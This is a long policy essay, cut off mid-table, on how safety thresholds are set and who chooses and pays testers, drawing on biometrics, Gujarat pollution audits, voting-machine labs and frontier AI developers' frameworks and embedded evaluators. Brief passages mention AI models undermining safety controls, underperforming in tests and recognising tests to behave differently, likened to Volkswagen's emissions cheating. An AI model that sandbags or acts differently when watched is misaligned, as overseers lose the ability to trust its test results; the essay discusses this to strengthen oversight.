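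The police chiefs' decision to raise the threshold looks like a correction, because they acted on new evidence even though it was inconvenient for them. The reversal looks more like capture. They didn't announce it, so the data regulator didn't know about it and couldn't object. Their new evidence was a count that mixed good leads with bad ones. Forces would also be unlikely to lobby to undo a change that had given them four times as many leads.

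None of this requires bad faith. No company stood to profit, and the police wanted to catch criminals, which is their job. The case is awkward for people who want government to set thresholds, because it shows that a public body can also gain from a pass. After *Bridges*, the police had a duty to find out whether their software was biased, and this time they did. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025) proposed a body with the power to set and enforce standards, and its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026. If the watchdog can approve or refuse changes to match settings, police chiefs will no longer be able to reverse a change privately within a month.

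### How Anthropic's policy changed

Frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare one version with the next. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready.

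| Version | Main change | Closest model release |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to act autonomously leads to more tests instead of requiring ASL-3 safeguards; routine tests every six months instead of three | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one; a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
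| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop "sophisticated insiders" | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of a doubling in the rate of progress | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |

Version 2.0 drew on a year of practice. Anthropic had found that three months was too short for careful testing, so it extended the deadline to six. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had concluded, too, that a model able to carry out simple tasks alone didn't necessarily need ASL-3 safeguards. SaferAI, the nonprofit that later scored 12 companies' frameworks, called the new version a step backwards because it replaced some measurable thresholds with vaguer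 descriptions. The changes were probably a correction, since Anthropic had new evidence and was open about its lapse, but extending a deadline after missing it invites suspicion. Version 2.1 mostly added detail and is easy to justify.

Version 2.2 is the hardest to defend. ASL-3 security is meant to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Until May 2025, the standard covered theft by most of Anthropic's own employees. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who had, or could get, special access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place.

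Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that outsiders couldn't tell how minor it was, because they didn't know how many employees had that kind of access. There is a decent argument for the new wording, since few companies can reliably stop a trusted engineer from stealing and ASL-3 was aimed mainly at criminals outside the company, but both points were just as true a year earlier. Anthropic offered no new evidence about insiders, and outsiders had almost no time to object. If its security had already met the old standard, it would have had little reason to change the wording that week. On the four questions, this looks like a company adjusting a requirement so that it could pass.

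Version 3.0 changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold more than it changed the threshold itself. The original policy allowed an exception to the pause only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster. By version 2.0, Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it gave up the unconditional promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet the security requirements for the highest levels without help from governments, and that governments had shown less interest in AI safety than it had hoped.

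Anthropic announced this change and explained it at length, and METR's policy director saw a draft. But the new evidence concerned rivals and politics, and did not show that a pause was unnecessary for safety. Anthropic answers the fourth question unusually clearly. It says it might have kept the promise if its competitors had made the same one. This honest answer is also the best argument for an industry body or a law, since a company can sincerely want a strict threshold and still abandon it because nobody else has one.

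Anthropic's later record is better. In November 2026, it volunteered that it had met its AI-research threshold, which a company bending its rules would hardly have done. The declaration committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the 2023 policy, since it no longer triggered an automatic pause, but by the end of the month Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models anyway.

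### OpenAI and the clause about rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the rating, after safeguards, was medium or below, and would continue developing a model only if the rating was high or below.

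In February 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that its safety framework would have rated high. It replaced that framework two months later. In the new version, the rating describes what a model can do before safeguards, and OpenAI may release a model rated High if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The old rule also let OpenAI count safeguards towards the rating, so the change loosened the threshold less than it might seem. But the old limit was a "medium" rating after safeguards, and the framework included a written description of what medium meant.

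OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It had rated several models medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release. It said it could deal with political manipulation better through its usage rules and misuse investigations. That may be true, since influence campaigns depend heavily on who runs the accounts. However, usage rules don't set a level of risk at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

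Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another change missing from OpenAI's published list. The company had promised to test versions of its models specially trained to bring out dangerous abilities, but it now required this only for models whose weights it planned to release. Outsiders could find the omission by comparing the old and new documents, which they couldn't have done with the British police. But they could do so only after the new version had taken effect.

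Under the most disputed addition, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

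The argument for the clause is that weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little risk if anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack. In that case, the safeguards prevent few attacks and mostly inconvenience honest users. But this assumes that the two models are equally useful to an attacker and equally easy to obtain, and that the rival's model will stay available. If the rival later fixes its safeguards or a government withdraws the model, OpenAI's model may become the easiest one to misuse.

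The clause could also let one company's carelessness weaken safeguards at others. Suppose three developers each promise to stay slightly safer than the least careful one. When the least careful developer drops its safeguards, the other two can lower theirs without breaking their promises. Each can correctly say that it added little risk, even though the public is less safe than before.

OpenAI does better on the first question than most organisations that change their thresholds, because it announced the conditions for a change before it needed one. A rival's release would also be new evidence of a kind. But OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met, and while the clause lets it lower its requirements, it did not promise to raise them if competitors introduced better safeguards.

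### Acting on a capability that they couldn't rule out

Developers have also applied stronger safeguards when the evidence was unclear, which is the best reply to the charge that they always interpret thresholds in their own favour.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, in the same month that it narrowed its security standard. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, but it couldn't clearly rule that out, although it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they weren't needed.

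In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Astra and the Critical level followed six months later.

These decisions meet most of the test's conditions. The companies had published the thresholds beforehand, acted on new results, and chose the more burdensome interpretation. Outsiders still had little chance to challenge the decisions, though they have less reason to object when a company errs towards caution.

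The thresholds in the early cases were fairly easy to meet, though. Anthropic and OpenAI could both release their models on time with filters that blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, and most customers would never have noticed. Anthropic relaxed the requirement that would have been much harder to meet, which was to stop a determined employee from stealing the weights. Astra is stronger evidence that thresholds hold, because OpenAI delayed its own work and training, but OpenAI itself still decided how long to stop and what would count as ready.

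### Making it harder to loosen a threshold

A developer could remove much of the suspicion about a looser threshold by applying it only to models it hasn't begun to test. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have decided in May 2025 that ASL-3 security needn't cover sophisticated insiders, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard before release. Critics would also have time to examine the change. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, since a company seldom tightens its own rules to get a product released.

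The drawback is that a mistaken threshold would last longer. If the second of the two imaginary months is closer to the truth, British police would have lost hundreds of genuine leads for every 1,000 searches while they waited for permission to return to the lower threshold. An outside body could grant a temporary exemption in such a case if the applicant published its reasons and evidence. The police would have had to publish a count of the correct identifications they lost, which they needed anyway to know whether the higher threshold was a mistake.

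## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

A company that wants to pass a test can look for a more lenient tester instead of trying to change the threshold. Suppose the law lets a factory chimney emit 150 units of dust, and the chimney emits 200. The owner can lobby for years to raise the limit, or hire an inspector who writes down 145. Outsiders who compared every version of the rule, as they have done with AI companies' safety frameworks, wouldn't detect the lenient inspector, because the rule wouldn't have changed.

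### How a tester goes soft

The simplest pressure on a tester is the prospect of repeat business. Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of $50,000 each time it tests a vendor's product, and the vendor comes back four times a year. If a strict report would send the vendor to a competitor, it would cost the laboratory $1 million over five years. Losing its accreditation over a false report would cost more, say $5 million, but with a 1-in-50 chance of getting caught, the expected loss is only $100,000. A laboratory that cared only about money would pass the product unless the chance of getting caught were above 1 in 5. If somebody else assigned laboratories to vendors, a strict report would lose no business, and even a 1-in-50 chance would be enough to deter a false one.

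A tester who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. Anyone can buy a phone and test its fingerprint reader, but studying an unreleased AI model requires the developer's permission. The developer can stop inviting a tester who embarrasses it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has made a related argument that regulatory capture is more likely in complex fields because officials have to learn the subject from the industry they regulate.

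The prospect of a later job in the industry may also influence testers, though the evidence is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers than their colleagues, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. Friendship and admiration can also sway testers who aren't seeking a job, an influence the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

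Whoever controls publication can distort the record even when every test is honest. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, the drugs' sponsors and researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

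### Telling capture from a decision the industry happens to like

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars are too quick to claim capture, often just because an industry benefited from a rule. They ask anyone alleging capture to show three things: what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute; that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and that the industry deliberately brought this about. By that standard, nobody has shown that vendors captured the FIDO Alliance when it relaxed its biometric limits.

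Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule does less good than it should but is still worth having, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule. A certificate from a lenient tester can be a case of strong capture, because buyers who trust it may stop checking for themselves.

They argue that, since capture comes in degrees, it is preventable and abolishing the regulator is rarely the best cure. The remedies their book discusses include giving consumer representatives an official role inside the agency, having a separate body review its decisions, and drawing on experts with different backgrounds.

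Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. These last two forms of influence bear most directly on testing, because developers fund much of the research on evaluating models and decide what outsiders may learn about them. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. These findings are the impressions of a small group, not measurements of influence. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government.

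### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

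The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so presumably some auditors weren't taking them.

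All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions entered the experiment. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half of the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not the dates.
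- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants so the researchers could check the accuracy of auditors' readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to Duflo and colleagues in a summary of the research. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's readings would sometimes differ from an engineer's, but they would differ in both directions and wouldn't cluster just below the limit. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to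 choose one in that range, since a very clean result might attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new one applied, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. In practice, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

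The experiment can't show which part of the system caused the effect, because every treated plant got all the parts. Random assignment, pooled payment, the higher fee and the back-checks could each explain much of it. The one exception is the pay for accuracy, which started a year later than the rest, and Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that it helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

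Credit ratings offer some evidence about the effect of who pays, separate from who chooses. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, because Standard & Poor's started giving higher ratings. Nobody randomised the change, but it is hard to think of another reason for the gap to close then.

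### Voting machines and the Ciber laboratory

The US government improved its supervision of the laboratories that test voting machines but let manufacturers go on choosing and paying them. In the 1990s, an association of state election officials began approving voting systems that had passed tests at private laboratories, known as independent testing authorities. The manufacturers chose and paid these laboratories, and the reports were generally confidential.

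After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress created the Election Assistance Commission, which took over accrediting the laboratories that test voting systems. In the summer of 2006 its assessors visited Ciber, which had tested the software of most of the country's electronic voting systems. They found that Ciber wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had carried out all the required tests. The commission barred Ciber from approving new machines but didn't tell the public. Americans voted that November on machines that Ciber had cleared, and learned of the problem from the *New York Times* in January 2007.

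For years nobody with authority had checked Ciber's work, and the manufacturers had little reason to complain about a laboratory that skipped tests. None of this proves that Ciber passed bad machines to please its clients, and its careless record-keeping could have other causes.

The federal programme that followed was stricter. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme assesses each laboratory, and the commission approves the test plans, publishes the reports and makes the final decision on each machine. It also showed that it would act against a laboratory. In 2008 it suspended SysTest, one of the first two it had accredited, over undocumented test methods and unqualified staff. (The other was iBeta, which now also tests biometric products.)

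But manufacturers still choose a laboratory from the accredited list and pay it directly. Under a bill introduced in 2007 by Rush Holt, a congressman from New Jersey, manufacturers would have paid fees set by the commission into an escrow account, and the commission would have picked the laboratory at random. Duflo and colleagues later tested a similar system in Gujarat. Holt's bill got through committee but never reached a vote in the full House.

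In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had university researchers attack three voting systems that had already passed the national tests. They found serious weaknesses in all three, and Bowen withdrew the state's approval and restored it only under strict conditions. Not all of those weaknesses can be blamed on how the testing laboratories were paid, because the researchers were trying to break in, while the laboratories had been checking the machines against standards that demanded little security. A well-paid, independent tester could have been using the same poor standards.

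### METR's terms with Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models or reviewed documents a company gave them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a model during training.

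Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

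Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a respectable reason for redactions, which is that some safety information would help criminals or competitors. But redactions can remove most of what a reader would need. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic used a broader right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

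METR is funded by donations and doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give METR free access to their models. Donations remove the pressure of fees, but METR still needs that access, which only a few companies can provide.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

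The social ties are a fair concern, but METR has published findings unfavorable to the companies that host it. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes in response. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and reported new weaknesses in both. This is good evidence against strong capture, but it can't rule out milder kinds, because outsiders don't see the criticisms that a tester decides not to make.

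Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Even examiners with legal powers can grow too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks and found its examiners too deferential. One person told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks.

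Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. So Accenture has both fees and a business relationship to lose. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

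### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

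Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

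Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found that such a model deceived people, the committee would know but the public wouldn't. This restriction is serious because the model that matters may be unreleased, as Astra was in August.

Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony from its own staff. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

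| Question | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each of Transluce's staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | METR's donors; Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for its computing |
| Who sets the scope? | METR has about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams | OpenAI agrees a separate scope with each assessor |
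| Who can redact? | Anthropic, within categories that it interprets | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can delay or block a report? | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays; Transluce can't report on internal-only models |

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx argues that evaluators learn from employees what they have missed. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded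 assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Goodfire is the least like an independent tester. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like a contractor's, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a tester whose client might one day buy it still has more than its fee at stake.

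### The auditing proposals of January 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a full system of outside audits for AI companies. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, not just its released products. They would choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company had selected.

The proposal sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 matches current best practice and would be the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at Levels 3 and 4. So a favourable audit in 2026 can't rule out that the developer has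 hidden something important.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They are less definite about payment, calling for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company, which is cautious given the evidence from Gujarat. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably do some of these audits. They know the practical problems better than most people, but they also have an interest in how much auditing the law requires and on what terms.

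The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign accounting firms that the American board could inspect with firms whose governments kept it out, and found that the inspectable firms warned investors more often about clients in trouble. But career interests can compromise inspectors, and inspection loses much of its value when auditors know which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former and current board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

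### Evidence for each safeguard

Nobody has run a controlled trial of any of these safeguards in an AI company, so the case for them rests mainly on evidence from other industries. Hidden test data is a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school mathematics problems that closely resembled a popular public test and kept them secret. Several families of language models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this. NIST keeps its face recognition photos from vendors to prevent the same problem.

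A duty to act on failure has the least evidence behind it. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) had the regulator inspect a random set of plants about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but mostly ones the regulator didn't punish severely, and pollution hardly fell. This suggests that finding a failure achieves little without consequences. It doesn't show that a legal duty to act would help, since a regulator with no discretion might waste effort on trivial breaches.

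| Safeguard | Supporting case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the tested company assigns the tester | Gujarat audits | Randomised trial, but only as part of a package |
| Payment from a pool or another independent source | Gujarat audits; bond ratings before and after 1974 | Randomised trial of the package; observational evidence on payment alone |
| Hidden test data | New mathematics problems for language models | Direct comparison of scores on public and secret questions |
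| The tester's right to publish | Antidepressant trials | **No direct evidence.** The trials show the harm of selective publication, not that this right cures it |
| Unannounced back-checks | Gujarat audits; inspections of foreign accounting firms | Randomised trial of the package; observational evidence on inspections |
| A duty to act on failure | Extra inspections in Gujarat; the Ciber laboratory | **No direct evidence.** Both cases show only what can happen without one |

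## How far do lessons from biometrics apply to frontier AI?

Some lessons from biometrics may fail for frontier AI. Testers can count a biometric system's errors and repeat the count. The back-checks in Gujarat worked for a similar reason, since an engineer could go back to a chimney and measure the dust again. Nobody can check in the same way whether an AI model would help to cause a pandemic. Each difference between biometrics and frontier AI affects the five views differently.

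### What a clean test can show

Suppose a tester runs N independent trials and sees no errors. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can easily get through a short test. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The tester looks for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

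FIDO uses a statistical rule called the rule of three to decide how many volunteers it needs. The rule is also popular in medicine. NIST (2015) lists a 1983 medical journal article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?"

Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no errors. For fingerprints, the FIDO Alliance lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as separate test subjects, so 123 volunteers can supply all the comparisons. These comparisons aren't fully independent, because one finger that matches others easily will appear in hundreds of pairs. This makes the uncertainty somewhat larger than it would be with independent trials, but a laboratory can still do the test in a few weeks.

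A tester can also count how many of 30,000 known attacks get past an AI model's safeguards, but real attackers don't pick at random from the tester's list. Once somebody finds a method that works, thousands of people can copy it, and the next 30,000 attempts may all succeed. There have been no catastrophes to count, and ten years without one would, taken alone, rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%.

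Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, less than once in a billion flight hours, is far stricter than any test could confirm. Test flights would have to run for three billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the number's origin in its *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all such faults combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

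Manufacturers meet the limit by calculation. If a component fails once in a million hours, and its backup has an unnoticed fault no more than a thousandth of the time, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. This works only if the two faults are independent. The FAA's binding regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and separately rules out designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance on what "extremely improbable" means.

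Frontier AI has no components with known failure rates, and some of the people who use it are trying to cause harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says complete models of the risk are extremely difficult to build and recommends starting with a few scenarios. Even one scenario is hard to model. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a particular attack. If 100 people a year would seriously attempt it, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most one in a million. If 10,000 people would attempt it, the limit falls to one in 100 million. Nobody knows how many people would attempt it, and no trial could measure such a small change.

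Developers test for abilities that an attacker would need. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept this for now in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but want the reasoning to start from risk. A company would state how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit on risk.

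The lack of an error count for frontier AI most weakens the view that testers should publish error rates and let deployers choose the threshold, because there is no error rate to publish. It gives developers a better claim to propose capability thresholds, which take detailed technical knowledge to set. But it also makes developers' choices harder to check, which strengthens the case for basing those thresholds on a public limit on risk.

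Some AI harms happen often enough that we can count them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI programming agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. Publishing figures could work better for crimes like this than for pandemics.

### Does the test measure the danger?

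A biometric tester knows the right answer to every comparison, apart from occasional clerical errors, but can't be sure the results will hold outside the laboratory. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, warns that people who strongly object to a technology are unlikely to volunteer to test it, and that volunteers will never perfectly represent the eventual users. FIDO's false accept test also covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger or face and don't try to imitate anyone. The FIDO Alliance notes that the result gives no information about a determined attacker, so it tests fakes separately.

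Biometric testers can reduce these problems by testing on a real street, as the National Physical Laboratory did. Testers of dangerous capabilities can't watch a real biological attack, so they use substitutes. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the usual ones. The quickest is to compare a new model's scores in subjects such as biology with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. Testers can also look for a particular skill that experts think would remove an obstacle for attackers, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of an attack with harmless materials.

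Such a simulation can be a human uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary tools. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as it did in Gujarat, but it can't make the task realistic. Volunteers may have a few days, whereas a determined group could take months. Unlike the volunteers, the group would also have to buy materials without attracting police attention.

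Uplift trials need to be large. Researchers need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of novices who succeed. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is weak evidence of safety, just as a small street trial that finds no significant racial difference is weak evidence of fairness.

Under-elicitation, or failing to get a model to show its full ability, is another problem. A face recognition vendor wants a high score and will submit its best version, but a developer whose model faces extra restrictions if it does well has an incentive to score low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the tester's.

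Even a well-run test can become saturated, meaning that the best models answer almost everything correctly and the test no longer separates better models from worse ones. A saturated test can't show that a model is safe, because the model can answer its questions, or that the model is dangerous, because the real task may be much harder. Testers then have to write harder questions, and any threshold tied to the old test becomes useless. Recent models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests could be as misleading as the test emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars.

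These problems weaken the case for letting developers decide alone, since developers would benefit from weak testing and outsiders would struggle to notice it. They also count against a legislature writing a named test into law, because the test could be out of date before the law took effect. An agency or standards body that can replace tests quickly would cope better, provided its testers have enough access to a model to find the limits of what it can do.

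### The same answers can pass or fail

Testers also have to decide how to combine a model's answers into a score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models answered each one several times. The results for the five best models depended heavily on the scoring rule.

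| Scoring rule | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
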